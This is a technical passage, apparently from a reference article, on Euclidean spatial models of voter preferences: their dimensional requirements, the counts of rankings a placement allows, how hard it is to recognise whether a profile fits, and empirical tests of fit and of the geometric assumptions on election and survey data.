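A profile of n people and m alternatives can contain a circular profile as large as the smaller of n and m, so some profiles need min(n − 1, m − 1) dimensions. That many dimensions always suffice if there are at least as many people as alternatives. If there are fewer people, the number that guarantees a fit is either n − 1 or n, depending on m. Thorburn and colleagues state the theorem with both possibilities, and Elkind and colleagues listed determining which is correct as an open problem in 2022.

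The exact number is known if rankings can include ties and each person must be equally far from any alternatives they rank equal. It is min(n, m − 1). Suppose one person likes a best and is indifferent between b and c, while another likes c best and is indifferent between a and b. On a line, the first person must be midway between b and c, and a must lie between b and c to be nearest. The second person must be midway between a and b, but then c is the farthest alternative, not the nearest. Two people and three alternatives can therefore need two dimensions, whereas one is always enough for them if the rankings are strict.

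Bulteau and Chen found by computer that a plane is enough to represent any three people's strict rankings of up to seven alternatives. They could always take one ranking as the reference, which left 12,693,241 essentially different profiles. For each profile, their program put the three people at random points and added the alternatives one at a time, each in the area where its distances from the people agreed with all three rankings. If that area was empty, the program started again. It eventually found a placement for every profile.

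A plane cannot represent every set of three people's rankings of eight alternatives. In Bogomolnaia and Laslier's counterexample, all three people rank one alternative, z, fifth. Each of the other seven alternatives is preferred to z by a different group, such as person 1 alone, only persons 1 and 2, or all three people. Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues (2025) call this the 3-8 pattern in *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences*.

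A geometric argument shows why it cannot fit. Suppose each person is at the center of a circle that passes through z. Each person prefers to z exactly those alternatives that are inside their circle. The seven other alternatives must therefore lie in seven different regions, and there is always an eighth region outside all three circles. But three circles that share z cannot make eight regions. Inversion, which moves a point at distance r from z to distance 1/r in the same direction, turns the three circles into straight lines, and three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions.

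The same construction works in any number of dimensions d, with d + 1 people and $2^{d+1}$ alternatives. For four people in three dimensions, the smallest number of alternatives that can cause a failure is between 6 and 16, and Bulteau and Chen leave its exact value open.

### How many rankings one placement allows

Once the alternatives have their positions, the bisectors between them determine which rankings anyone can hold. For m alternatives in d dimensions, the largest possible number is

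$$R(m,d) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} c(m,\,m-k),$$

where c(m, j), an unsigned Stirling number of the first kind, counts the ways to rearrange m items so that the rearrangement has exactly j cycles. A cycle is a set of items that move into one another's places in turn, and an item that stays put is a cycle by itself. For ten alternatives, the first four terms are 1, 45, 870 and 9,450, which gives 46 rankings on a line, 916 in a plane and 10,366 in three dimensions.

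I. J. Good and Nicolaus Tideman published the formula in *Stirling numbers and a geometric structure from voting theory* (1977), although Dvořák and colleagues note that Bennett and Hays had found it earlier. Smith (2014) gives a short proof by adding the alternatives one at a time. The m-th alternative brings m − 1 new bisectors, one for each alternative already there. The old bisectors cut each new one into R(m − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one old region in two. The new bisectors never cross inside an old region, because a point equally far from the new alternative and a, and also from the new alternative and b, is equally far from a and b, and so lies on an old bisector. The splits therefore simply add up:

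$$R(m,d) = R(m-1,d) + (m-1)\,R(m-1,d-1).$$

With nine alternatives, a Euclidean model can represent at most 583 rankings in a plane and 37 on a line. Adding a tenth alternative therefore raises the maximum in a plane to 583 + 9 × 37 = 916.

Smith also tabulates the corresponding numbers for models that rank by inner product, where only the direction of the person's vector matters. For ten alternatives, with 3,628,800 possible rankings, the numbers are:

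| Dimensions | Rankings by distance | Share of all rankings | Rankings by inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.001% | 2 |
| 2 | 916 | 0.03% | 90 |
| 3 | 10,366 | 0.3% | 1,742 |
| 4 | 73,639 | 2% | 18,990 |
| 5 | 342,964 | 9% | 128,288 |
| 6 | 1,066,644 | 29% | 557,640 |
| 7 | 2,239,344 | 62% | 1,575,648 |
| 8 | 3,265,920 | 90% | 2,903,040 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% | 3,628,800 |

If all the embeddings have the same length, the smaller numbers in the last column apply even when we rank by distance, because every bisector then passes through the origin.

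The share of possible rankings that a Euclidean model allows stays small until the number of dimensions is close to the number of alternatives. Smith notes that, for m alternatives in d dimensions, this share equals the probability that a random rearrangement of m items has at least m − d cycles. A random rearrangement of 100 items has about five cycles on average, so with 100 alternatives it takes 95 dimensions to allow more than half of all rankings.

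Moving the alternatives changes which rankings are possible but not how many, barring coincidences such as three alternatives in a plane falling on one line. Four alternatives in a plane allow 18 of the 24 rankings. If d lies inside the triangle formed by a, b and c, nobody can rank it last, and the six missing rankings are those that put d last. If the four instead form a convex quadrilateral, each can come last for somebody, and a different six rankings are missing. A modeller who can choose the positions after seeing the data will naturally choose them so that the missing rankings are ones nobody holds. The count is therefore only a rough guide to how restrictive the model is. A plane can fit at most 916 rankings of ten alternatives, but a much smaller set may not fit either. The 3-8 pattern, for example, has only three rankings and does not fit.

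### How hard it is to check

Fast methods exist for deciding whether a profile fits on a line. In the previous section's unfolding example, the rankings determined the order of the alternatives, and every remaining condition compared an ideal point with a midpoint. These conditions are linear, and computers can solve large systems of them quickly. In 1994, Doignon and Falmagne published the first method whose running time grows only as a power of the numbers of people and alternatives.

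In two or more dimensions, the conditions contain the product $w \cdot (x_a - x_b)$, in which both factors are unknown. Peters (2017) proved in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* that for every fixed number of dimensions above one, the problem is exactly as hard as the existential theory of the reals, which asks whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and probably harder.

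Half of the proof is immediate, since comparisons of squared distances are polynomial inequalities. For the other half, Peters starts from a problem about lines in a plane (or hyperplanes in higher dimensions) that was already known to be this hard. The input is a list of patterns such as "on the positive side of line 1 and the negative side of line 2", and the task is to decide whether some arrangement of lines has a region for every pattern. Peters turns each line i into two alternatives, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and each pattern into a voter. Every voter ranks both $a_1$ and $b_1$ above both $a_2$ and $b_2$, and so on, and the voter's pattern determines the order within each pair.

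If this profile fits in a plane, the bisectors between $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the required lines. Conversely, if suitable lines exist, Peters puts the voters close together, one in each required region, and puts $a_i$ and $b_i$ far away on opposite sides of line i, at equal distances from it, so that line i is their bisector. Each pair lies farther out than the one before, so all the voters rank the pairs in the right order. A fast test for Euclidean preferences would therefore also be a fast test for whether suitable lines exist.

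For some profiles that fit, every placement with rational coordinates requires a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of people and alternatives. No algorithm can write out such a placement in polynomial time, even if P = NP. Software that stores each coordinate in 64 bits can therefore fail to find a placement that exists.

In two or more dimensions, no finite list of forbidden patterns can identify which profiles fit. Peters shows that there are arbitrarily large profiles that do not fit, even though removing any one alternative would make them fit. Single-peaked preferences, by contrast, can be characterised by two forbidden patterns. Using city-block distance helps a little, because deciding whether a profile fits is then in NP. After guessing the order of all the points along each axis, we only have to check linear conditions.

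All of this concerns the worst case, and real data are often easier because they fail to fit in a plane for simple reasons. Peters tried a general-purpose solver on PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and it could not decide any of the non-trivial profiles he gave it within an hour. Dvořák and colleagues first look for quick proofs that a profile cannot fit. Suppose Ann is the only voter who prefers a to b. The bisector between a and b then separates her from everyone else, so she must be at a corner of the polygon formed by stretching a rubber band around all the ideal points. If Ben is also alone in some preference, and Ann and Ben are the only two voters who hold a third, they must be at neighbouring corners. A corner has only two neighbours, so if the rankings give Ann three, the profile cannot fit in a plane.

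This test and the 3-8 pattern identify most of the real profiles that do not fit. With further methods, Dvořák and colleagues reduced the number of undecided PrefLib profiles from 343 to 60 and resolved 98.7% of the library in under a second per profile.

Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová had already shown that at least 91.5% of the library does not fit in a plane. But large electorates fail this test very easily. A plane can represent at most 18 of the 24 possible rankings of any four candidates, so an electorate fails even if only one voter holds a nineteenth.

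## How large is the error when there are too few dimensions?

One unusual voter can prevent an electorate from fitting exactly in a plane, even if the plane represents almost all of its voters' preferences correctly. We therefore need to know how many comparisons a low-dimensional model gets wrong, as well as how often it fails to fit exactly. Thorburn and colleagues studied both in the 2023 version of their paper. They assume that each person is equally likely to hold any of the m! possible strict rankings, independently of everyone else, which social choice theorists call an impartial culture.

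### Almost every large random profile fails

A profile cannot fit in d dimensions if it contains a circular profile of size d + 2, so Thorburn and colleagues calculate how likely random rankings are to contain one. For a plane, take four alternatives A, B, C and D. Four of their 24 possible orders, ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, make up one circular profile. If 100 people each rank the alternatives at random, the chance that all four of these orders appear is 94%.

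If q is this probability for one group of d + 2 alternatives, then separate groups behave independently, and the chance of a misfit is at least

$$1 - (1-q)^{\lfloor m/(d+2) \rfloor},$$

where the exponent is the number of separate groups. Ten alternatives contain two groups of four, so at least 99.7% of random profiles with 100 people and ten alternatives do not fit in a plane.

The bound leaves out the other circular orders of each group, all overlapping groups, and all other causes of misfit. In this example the true figure is practically 100%, because a plane can represent only 18 of the 24 orders of four alternatives. By this reference's own calculation, the chance that 100 random people leave six orders unused is below one in 20 million.

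The bound is very weak for small groups. With six people and eight alternatives, it guarantees only that at least 0.2% of profiles fail. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová, in *Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences* (2023), tested 10,000 random profiles of each size. With eight candidates, almost all profiles fit in a plane when there were four voters, and almost none did when there were six.

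### A cap on the rankings one placement can represent

To bound the error, Thorburn and colleagues first need a limit on how many rankings a single placement of the alternatives can represent. They take every possible circular profile of size d + 2 and ban one of its rankings, so that no such profile can occur in full. They number the alternatives and always ban the ranking that puts the lowest number first. They use this method instead of the exact formula from the previous section.

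A complete ranking survives if alternative 1 is in one of the last d + 1 places, alternative 2 is in one of the last d + 1 places once we delete alternative 1, and so on until only d + 1 alternatives remain. Each deleted alternative had d + 1 possible places, and the remaining ones can have any order, so the number of surviving rankings is

$$\hat r = (d+1)!\,(d+1)^{m-d-1}.$$

Thorburn and colleagues give a recursive formula and write that the banned share has no closed form. The simplification is original to this report. For ten alternatives in a plane, the cap is 6 × 3⁷ = 13,122, about 14 times the exact maximum of 916.

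The proof also claims that this ban removes as few rankings as possible, which is false. For four alternatives on a line it leaves eight rankings, but the following nine contain no circular profile of size three:

abcd, abdc, bacd, badc, bdac, bdca, dbac, dbca, dcba.

In a circular profile of size three, each alternative comes first once and last once. Here b is never last among a, b and c or among a, b and d, and c is never first among a, c and d or among b, c and d. Both methods ban eight orders of three alternatives, one from each possible circular profile. But the number of complete rankings removed depends on how much the banned orders overlap, and these bans remove 15 instead of 16.

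According to *Bipartite peak-pit domains* (2023), Johnson in 1978 and Craven in 1992 had already made the same guess, that no set of rankings larger than the line's cap of $2^{m-1}$ could rule out majority cycles. The nine rankings above follow a scheme that Peter Fishburn published in 1996. *A heuristic search algorithm for discovering large Condorcet domains* (2023) lists other sets of nine inside Fishburn's 20 rankings of five alternatives. For eight alternatives the cap is 128, but *The Largest Condorcet Domains on 8 Alternatives* (2023) reports a set of 224 and shows that it is the largest possible. The gap keeps widening as $m$ increases, since *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (2026) constructs sets whose size grows at least as fast as $2.198^m$.

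Despite this mistake, the cap is high enough for Euclidean models, because distance rules out more than just circular profiles. For ten alternatives, the cap is at least as large as the exact maximum in one to eight dimensions. But it is loose and its proof is faulty, and the exact formula makes it unnecessary.

### The nearest ranking the model allows

The third result concerns the size of the error when a new person is added to a d-dimensional model already fitted to a profile. The person's ranking is drawn at random from all m! possibilities. We can place their ideal point anywhere, but the alternatives stay fixed. The error is the swap distance between the person's ranking and the nearest ranking that an ideal point can produce.

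Thorburn and colleagues treat the $\hat r$ allowed rankings as a random selection from all m! rankings, and calculate the chance that none of them is within k swaps of the new ranking. Summing this chance over k = 0, 1, 2, ... gives the expected distance. They use $(m-1)^k$ as a generous estimate of the number of rankings within k swaps. They conclude that the expected error can be at least 7% of the maximum distance, which means the model gets at least one pair in 14 wrong. For a plane, their formula gives 7.0% with six or seven alternatives and 6.2% with ten.

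The proof wrongly assumes that scattering the allowed rankings at random minimises the expected distance, as an example with three alternatives shows. Their six rankings form a ring, abc, bac, bca, cba, cab, acb, in which neighbours are one swap apart. If the model allows two rankings on opposite sides of the ring, each of the other four is one swap from an allowed ranking, and the mean distance is 4/6, or 0.67. If the two rankings are chosen at random, the expected mean distance is 0.87. This expected value is an average over all possible choices, so it can never be lower than the mean distance for the best choice.

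We can avoid both faulty steps by counting. The following bound is this reference's own calculation, for ten alternatives in a plane. There are at most 916 allowed rankings, however the modeller places the alternatives. Each has nine neighbours one swap away, so at most 916 × 10 rankings are within one swap of an allowed one. The same reasoning works for larger distances:

| Swaps | Rankings within that distance of one ranking | Rankings within that distance of any allowed ranking | Share of all 3,628,800 |
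|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | at most 916 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 10 | at most 9,160 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 54 | at most 49,464 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 209 | at most 191,444 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 649 | at most 594,484 | 16.4% |
| 5 | 1,717 | at most 1,572,772 | 43.3% |

The expected distance is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that the distance is more than k. From the table, this is at least

$$1.000 + 0.997 + 0.986 + 0.947 + 0.836 + 0.567 = 5.33.$$

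A two-dimensional model of ten alternatives therefore gets at least 5.3 of a random person's 45 pairs wrong on average, or about 12%. For seven alternatives, the same method gives a lower bound of 8.0%, so the published lower bound of 7% is correct, although its proof is flawed.

The counting argument also makes one of the paper's assumptions unnecessary. Thorburn and colleagues require the fitted profile to contain at least as many different rankings as the model can represent, because a smaller profile might fit perfectly. But a perfect fit to the people in the profile doesn't make the model any more likely to fit a new person with a random ranking. Once the alternatives have their positions, the model can represent only 916 rankings, however many people's rankings were used to choose those positions.

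### More alternatives make the error worse

As a share of the maximum distance, the true error grows with the number of alternatives. Thorburn and colleagues note that their bound on this share looks less severe when there are more alternatives, but that is because $(m-1)^k$ overcounts more and more as k grows.

We can see why with 100 alternatives, which have 4,950 pairs. A random ranking disagrees with any given ranking on half of these pairs on average, or 2,475, with a standard deviation of only 168. A planar model allows about 12 million rankings. The number of disagreements has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, so the closest of N rankings is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations below the mean. For 12 million rankings, that is 5.7 standard deviations, or 959 pairs. The expected error is therefore at least 1,516 pairs, or 31% of the total. The same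 calculation for 1,000 alternatives gives a lower bound of 42%.

Since a model never has more than $m^{2d}$ rankings to choose from, the error as a share of all pairs is at least roughly

$$\frac12 - \frac23\sqrt{\frac{d\ln m}{m}}.$$

If d stays fixed while m grows, the error approaches one half, the same as if we gave every person the same ranking. To prevent this, d has to grow at least in proportion to m/ln m. These results are this reference's own calculations and apply only to random rankings.

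### Measured errors, and a ceiling for any population

Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, measured the same kind of error directly. They put eight alternatives at random positions, listed all the rankings that the placement allows, and calculated the distance from each of the 40,320 possible rankings to the nearest allowed one. They repeated this for ten placements in each space, and the averages hardly varied:

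| Space | Rankings allowed | Average error in swaps (of 28) | Average error as a share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed ranking | 1 | 14.0 | 50% |
| Line | 29 | 8.7 | 31% |
| Plane | 351 | 6.1 | 22% |
| Three dimensions | 2,311 | 3.9 | 14% |

Counting alone gives a lower bound of 9.5% for the plane, less than half the measured value. Much of the difference arises because the rankings a plane allows are close together. If these 351 rankings were well separated, they would have 2,457 neighbours in total, seven each, but they have only 988 outside the set. In simulations with up to 20 alternatives, Faliszewski and colleagues found that Euclidean models covered the possible rankings less well as the number of alternatives grew.

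With eight alternatives, sets of rankings drawn at random covered the space almost as well as sets that Faliszewski and colleagues had optimised to cover it. So although the assumption about random placement in Thorburn and colleagues' proof is false, it is close to true for eight alternatives.

These measurements also give an upper bound on the best model's error for real people. Suppose we assign the eight alternatives' names to the eight positions in one of the random planar placements in every possible way. For any one person, the average error over all these assignments is the same as for a random ranking, about 22%, because shuffling the names turns that person's ranking into every possible ranking equally often. The average over the whole population is therefore also about 22%, so at least one assignment has an error no larger than that.

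Random rankings are therefore the worst possible population for a modeller who can choose the best placement. For eight alternatives, the representational error of the best fit is at most about 31% of pairs on a line, 22% in a plane and 14% in three dimensions, whatever people prefer. This argument is original to this reference, and it does not show how hard it is to find the best placement. The three people in the first section who each ranked a different alternative last are enough to produce the maximum error for three alternatives on a line, one pair in nine.

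### How far real rankings differ from random ones

Some alternatives are popular with nearly everyone, and people who agree about one pair of alternatives often agree about others. Both patterns can bring the error below the ceiling.

Dvořák and colleagues found that 7,300 of the 7,743 sets of complete rankings in PrefLib do not fit exactly in a plane, while 383 do. But 4,930 of the 7,743 sets come from two collections of sports rankings, and a ranking of teams or athletes doesn't usually express anyone's taste.

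Escoffier and colleagues calculated a more useful figure, the share of voters whose complete rankings fit in a plane together. For each PrefLib profile with five to eight candidates, they started with the most common rankings and added less common ones as long as their program could find a placement. The last column below, calculated from the formula in the previous section, is the share of all possible rankings that a plane allows. If a very large electorate ranked the candidates at random, no placement could fit a larger share of voters.

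| Candidates | Real voters who fit together in a plane | Possible rankings that fit together in a plane |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 38% |
| 6 | 58% | 14% |
| 7 | 60% | 4% |
| 8 | 42% | 0.9% |

Real rankings come much closer to fitting in a plane than random ones do, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because some profiles have so few voters that they fit automatically. Only 80 of the library's profiles with five to eight candidates do not fit automatically. However, the method adds rankings in a fixed order, so it may miss larger groups that would fit.

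One dimension fits far fewer voters than two, at least in the one election for which Escoffier and colleagues give a comparison, the Irish general election of 2002. They cite results by Sui and co-authors, who found that the best left-to-right order of the candidates made the rankings of only 2.9% of voters single-peaked in Dublin West and 0.4% in Dublin North. With two orders and a two-dimensional version of single-peakedness, the figures rose to 66% and 47%. Single-peakedness is a weaker requirement than fitting a one-dimensional Euclidean model, so such a model could not have fit more than 2.9% of voters in Dublin West or 0.4% in Dublin North.

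All these percentages count a voter whose ranking is one swap away from the model the same as a voter who disagrees with it about everything. In the Sushi survey, a standard test set for ranking methods, 5,000 people in Japan ranked ten kinds of sushi, and nearly all the rankings are different. A plane allows at most 916 rankings, so no planar model can reproduce the complete rankings of more than about a fifth of the respondents. Yet if all the remaining respondents were two swaps from an allowed ranking, the model would still order about 96% of their pairs correctly. Swap distance is a better measure of the model's usefulness, and it can't be calculated from the share of voters who fit exactly.

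Comparing whole elections with simulated ones provides indirect evidence. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) maps real elections from PrefLib by their similarity to one another and to elections generated by standard models. Most of the real elections lie between three kinds of simulated election: Euclidean elections, in which voters and candidates have random positions in two to ten dimensions; Mallows elections, in which rankings scatter around one shared ranking; and urn elections, in which voters often copy earlier voters. Many real elections also lie in an area of the map where none of the models generates elections.

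A two-dimensional Euclidean model can have a small error on an election close to the Mallows type, in which voters' rankings are noisy copies of one shared ranking, even though nothing about the election is spatial. If each voter's ranking differs from the shared ranking on 10% of pairs, a model that gives everyone the shared ranking already orders 90% of pairs correctly. Only accuracy above that 90% can be credited to the voters' ideal points.

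### Separating a poor model from too little data

Held-out prediction, which fits a model to some answers and tests it on others, can separate representational error from estimation error. One way is to repeat Thorburn and colleagues' set-up with real people's rankings instead of random ones. This means placing ten alternatives using the rankings of a large group, then finding the allowed ranking nearest to each new person's complete ranking. The complete ranking determines where to put that person's ideal point, so almost all of the remaining disagreement is representational error.

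Next we give the model only ten of each new person's 45 answers and use it to predict the other 35. The increase in the error rate is estimation error, which should shrink as we reveal more answers.

Adding dimensions reduces representational error but tends to raise estimation error, so the best number of dimensions for prediction is usually smaller than the number that fits the data best.

People's inconsistency also limits how closely a model can match their answers. We can estimate this limit by asking some questions twice. Suppose people change 10% of their answers the second time. If each answer has the same independent chance of being a slip, that chance is about 5%, because the two answers differ whenever exactly one of them is a slip. A model that has plenty of data and still disagrees with 20% of the recorded answers would then disagree with about 16% of people's true preferences.

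It also matters which pairs the model gets wrong. Thorburn and colleagues point out that a recommender system mainly needs to order the few items a person likes most, and that a model may do this correctly even when it cannot represent the full ranking. Swap distance gives a mistake about the two best films the same weight as a mistake about the two worst, so tests of recommender systems should report the error among people's favourites separately.

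## Do people's preferences have the geometry the model assumes?

Besides having too few dimensions, an ideal-point model can be wrong about how people weigh the dimensions it has. An indifference curve joins alternatives that a person likes equally well. With straight-line distance in a plane, every indifference curve is a circle around the ideal point, which implies that:

- both issues count equally, so missing the ideal by one unit is equally bad on either;
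- everyone weights the issues in the same way;
- a miss in one direction is as bad as an equal miss in the opposite direction;
- what a person wants on one issue doesn't depend on what happens on the other.

How restrictive these four assumptions are depends on where the positions come from. If an algorithm sets the positions, it can stretch or skew the axes to remove any unequal weights or interactions that everybody shares. Then only lopsided losses and differences between people cause errors. If the positions are fixed in advance, such as tax rates or scores from voting records, all four assumptions matter.

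### Two people with the same ideal point

Suppose Carol and Dan both have the ideal point (0, 0) and compare p = (2, 0) with q = (0, 1). Carol weights the two issues equally. Her squared distances are 4 to p and 1 to q, so she prefers q. Dan gives the second issue nine times as much weight as the first. His weighted squared distances are 4 to p and 9 to q, so he prefers p.

A model with equal weights can reproduce Dan's choice only by moving his ideal point. If the point moves to (0.8, −0.4), for example, the squared distances are 1.6 to p and 2.6 to q. But the model then wrongly implies that Dan likes (0.8, −0.4) better than (0, 0). It also predicts that he prefers (0, −1) to p, although his true loss is 9 at (0, −1) and 4 at p.

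No other ideal point works either. Dan prefers both p and p′ = (−2, 0) to both q and q′ = (0, −1). For any ideal point w, the squared distances to p and p′ add up to 2‖w‖² + 8, and those to q and q′ add up to 2‖w‖² + 2. The first sum is always larger, so p and p′ can't both be closer to w than q and q′ are.

If the algorithm may also move the alternatives, it can fit Carol's and Dan's rankings exactly, because a plane can represent any two rankings. But the axes would then no longer stand for the two issues.

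### What the repairs cost

The most direct repair gives person i a weight $k_{ij}$ for each dimension j, so that the loss is

$$\sum_j k_{ij}(x_j-w_{ij})^2.$$

Only the ratios between the weights affect rankings, so this adds d − 1 numbers per person. If issues interact, the loss also needs terms that contain two deviations at once. With u and v for the deviations from the ideal on two issues, it becomes

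$$u^2+2h\,uv+k\,v^2, \qquad k>h^2.$$

The indifference curves are now tilted ellipses. When h is positive, overshooting on both issues is worse than overshooting on one and undershooting on the other by the same amounts. In d dimensions, the coefficients form a symmetric d × d matrix.

City-block distance changes the shape of indifference curves from circles to diamonds. For someone whose ideal point is (0, 0), the alternative (3, 0) is farther away than (2, 2) in a straight line (3 against 2.83), but nearer in city blocks (3 against 2 + 2 = 4).

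Another repair is the quality score discussed earlier, which raises or lowers an alternative for everybody. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Multidimensional Spatial Models of Elections* (Azrieli, 2010) describes agreement among voters about these scores as a standard assumption. With either city-block distance or a shared quality score, two people with the same ideal point would still have the same ranking, so neither repair can represent the difference between Carol and Dan.

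For 1,000 people and 100 alternatives, the repairs add the following to the 2,200 coordinates of a plane or the 11,000 of a ten-dimensional space:

| Change to the model | Extra numbers | In a plane | In ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal weights | n(d − 1) | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Personal weights and interactions | n(d(d + 1)/2 − 1) | 2,000 | 54,000 |
| City-block distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality score shared by all | m − 1 | 99 | 99 |
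| Personal quality score for every alternative | n(m − 1) | 99,000 | 99,000 |

City-block distance adds no numbers to the model, but it requires the right axes, because rotating them changes the distances. The model in the last row can fit any rankings, even without positions, so it predicts nothing unless we limit the size of the scores.

People who weight issues differently can also look like people in a space with more dimensions. If we multiply out the weighted loss in a plane, the terms that vary between alternatives form a weighted sum of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. An inner-product model with these four coordinates per alternative therefore reproduces the effect of the personal weights exactly. If two dimensions turn out to be too few, the analyst may have missed an issue, or people may care about the same two issues to different degrees.

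### Eight ways to vote and seven regions

Voting records can refute the claim that people vote for the nearest candidate, by straight-line distance in a plane, only if each person makes more than two choices. Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, therefore used data on Americans who voted for a president, a senator and a representative in the same election. The votes came from the American National Election Studies surveys for 2000, 2004 and 2008, and the candidates' positions came from a two-dimensional version of NOMINATE, which is based on votes in Congress.

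Each race had two candidates, so it had one bisector. Three bisectors divide a plane into at most seven regions, but there are eight ways to vote in three such races, so at least one combination of votes is impossible for any ideal point. The candidates' positions determine which. This test is stricter than fitting roll calls, where each dividing line can be placed wherever it best fits the votes. Candidates who had never held office had no voting record, so Henry and Mourifié gave them whichever available position in their party was most favourable to the model.

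Of the 1,549 voters, 50 (3.2%) chose the combination that is impossible under the model. This low rate is weaker support for the model than it appears, because 76% of the voters chose the same party three times, and such voters hardly test the model. The two parties' candidates are so far apart on the first axis that someone far enough to the left or right will nearly always choose one party throughout.

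The other 366 voters split their tickets, which they could do in six ways. If they had picked at random, about 17% would have chosen the impossible combination, and 14% did. The rate was 19% in 2000 (28 of 151), 17% in 2004 (17 of 102) and 4% in 2008 (5 of 113). In the first two elections, split-ticket voters avoided the impossible combination no better than chance. These rates are this reference's own calculations from the published counts.

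Henry and Mourifié then let each voter have their own ellipse. Different weights tilt the cuts and can change which combination is impossible. The share of voters who choose a combination still cannot exceed the share whose weights make it possible. They looked for a distribution of weights that satisfied every such limit, and rejected every one they tested at the 99% level. They tested only normal and log-normal distributions, so a more irregular mixture of voters might still fit.

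Adding a personal quality term, called valence, did reconcile the model with the data. Each voter likes or dislikes each candidate by a random amount unrelated to position, which shifts the cuts without tilting them. Three cuts enclose a triangle, and a large enough shift inverts it, making the missing combination possible and its opposite impossible. The random amounts needed a standard deviation of at least 0.13, about a fifth of the average squared distance between a Democrat and a Republican. With only the liberal–conservative axis, the minimum rose to 0.22, so the second axis helped somewhat to explain the data. At the minimum for two axes, the best-fitting ellipses gave the liberal–conservative axis about three times the weight of the social-issues axis.

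Henry and Mourifié interpret the personal term as a judgement of competence. Because the test assumes that voters know the candidates' true positions, the term could equally contain voters' mistakes about those positions or errors in measuring them.

### Do people add up differences?

Psychologists have long found that city-block distance describes judgements of similarity well when people perceive the dimensions separately, as they do with size and shape. *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria* (Humphreys and Laver, 2009) reviews the much smaller literature on politics. Enelow, Mendell and Ramesh compared city-block and straight-line distance using several statistical diagnostics and found city-block models better specified. Westholm used the distances between Norwegian survey respondents and parties on several issues to predict how warmly the respondents rated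 the parties. City-block distance fitted better than straight-line distance or its square. Grynaviski and Corrigan got a similar result for attitudes to US presidential candidates.

Humphreys and Laver did not test any voters, and they conclude that which distance, if any, is right for political preferences remains an open question. One difficulty is that ratings depend both on how people combine issues into an overall distance and on how quickly their liking falls as that distance grows. If a rating falls in a straight line as a party moves along one issue, we still can't tell how people combine issues, because Euclidean and city-block distances are identical when only one issue varies.

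Eguia (2013), in *On the spatial representation of preference profiles*, proposes estimating the exponent δ in a loss of the form $\sum_j |x_j-w_j|^\delta$ from data. Setting δ = 1 gives city-block distance, and δ = 2 gives squared straight-line distance. Individual choices can narrow the range of possible δ. If someone at (0, 0) weights two issues equally and prefers (3, 0) to (2, 2), then 3^δ must be less than 2 × 2^δ, so δ is below about 1.71. We have to know the person's weights to use such choices.

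The exponent has large consequences for groups. The three people from the plane in the first section are at (2, 1), (5, 3) and (1, 4), so the median is 2 on the first axis and 3 on the second. With straight-line distance, persons 1 and 2 both prefer (2.5, 2.5) to the median point, (2, 3). With city-block distance, neither does. Person 1 gains only from a move that goes down by more than it goes sideways, and person 2 only from one that goes right by more than it goes up or down. No move does both, and the other two pairs of people cannot agree on a change either.

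Humphreys and Laver show that with city-block distance and shared weights, this median is unbeatable for any three voters, and for any odd number of voters in a plane. In three dimensions, it was unbeatable in 66% of their simulations with five voters and 25% with 15. If three voters in a plane have different random weights, the probability that it is unbeatable falls to one in nine. The advantage of city-block distance depends heavily on people weighting the issues alike.

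### Budgets make issues interact

Even if people's tastes are simple, a budget can make their policy preferences interact. Suppose someone has an income of 12, and taxes pay for roads and schools. The person's utility is the product of road spending, school spending and the money left over. The best plan is 4 for each, with a utility of 64. Three other plans are equally far from it:

| Roads | Schools | Money left | Utility |
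|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 54 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 |

Circular indifference curves would make all three plans equally good. Tilted ellipses could represent the advantage of the last plan, in which the cut in school spending pays for the increase in road spending. But they would still make the first two plans equally good, since those miss the ideal point by the same amount in opposite directions. If the government fixes school spending at 8, the person wants to spend only 2 on roads. If income rises to 15, the ideal point moves from (4, 4) to (5, 5), although the person's tastes have not changed.

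Milyo (2000) argues in *A problem with Euclidean preferences in spatial models of politics* that this problem is general. Euclidean preferences over public spending cannot arise from a standard utility function if people value mixtures and face a fixed budget. In *Logical Deficiencies in Spatial Models* (Milyo, 2000), he makes the same objection to assuming that policy preferences are separable or that they stay the same when outside circumstances change. His argument applies to policies that compete for money and has less force for issues such as abortion.

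The political scientist Dean Lacy looked directly for interactions between issues in *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* (2001). If what you want on one issue depends on another, your survey answer about the first should depend on what you assume about the second, and an earlier question can change that assumption. Lacy found that question order affected answers on issues where many people had interacting preferences, but not where most people's preferences were separable.

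Garret Binding and Lukas Stoetzer found interactions in roll calls from the US Senate and the European Parliament (*Non-Separable Preferences in the Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Votes*, 2023). When their simulations included an interaction, a standard model instead estimated a correlation between legislators' positions on the two axes. We should expect this, since a change of axes can absorb any interaction that everyone shares. Votes alone cannot distinguish a shared interaction from correlated positions, so any estimate of the interaction also depends on assumptions about how the ideal points are distributed.

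Some preferences do not fit any ellipse. Glazer and Grofman, in *Limitations of the spatial model*, object that political preferences need not be convex, meaning that a compromise between two equally good policies can be worse than both. A town might reasonably rank half a railway below both a complete one and none at all. According to Thorburn and colleagues, Eguia has also questioned the utility functions, indifference curves and separability that the Euclidean model implies.

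### Is it a useful approximation?

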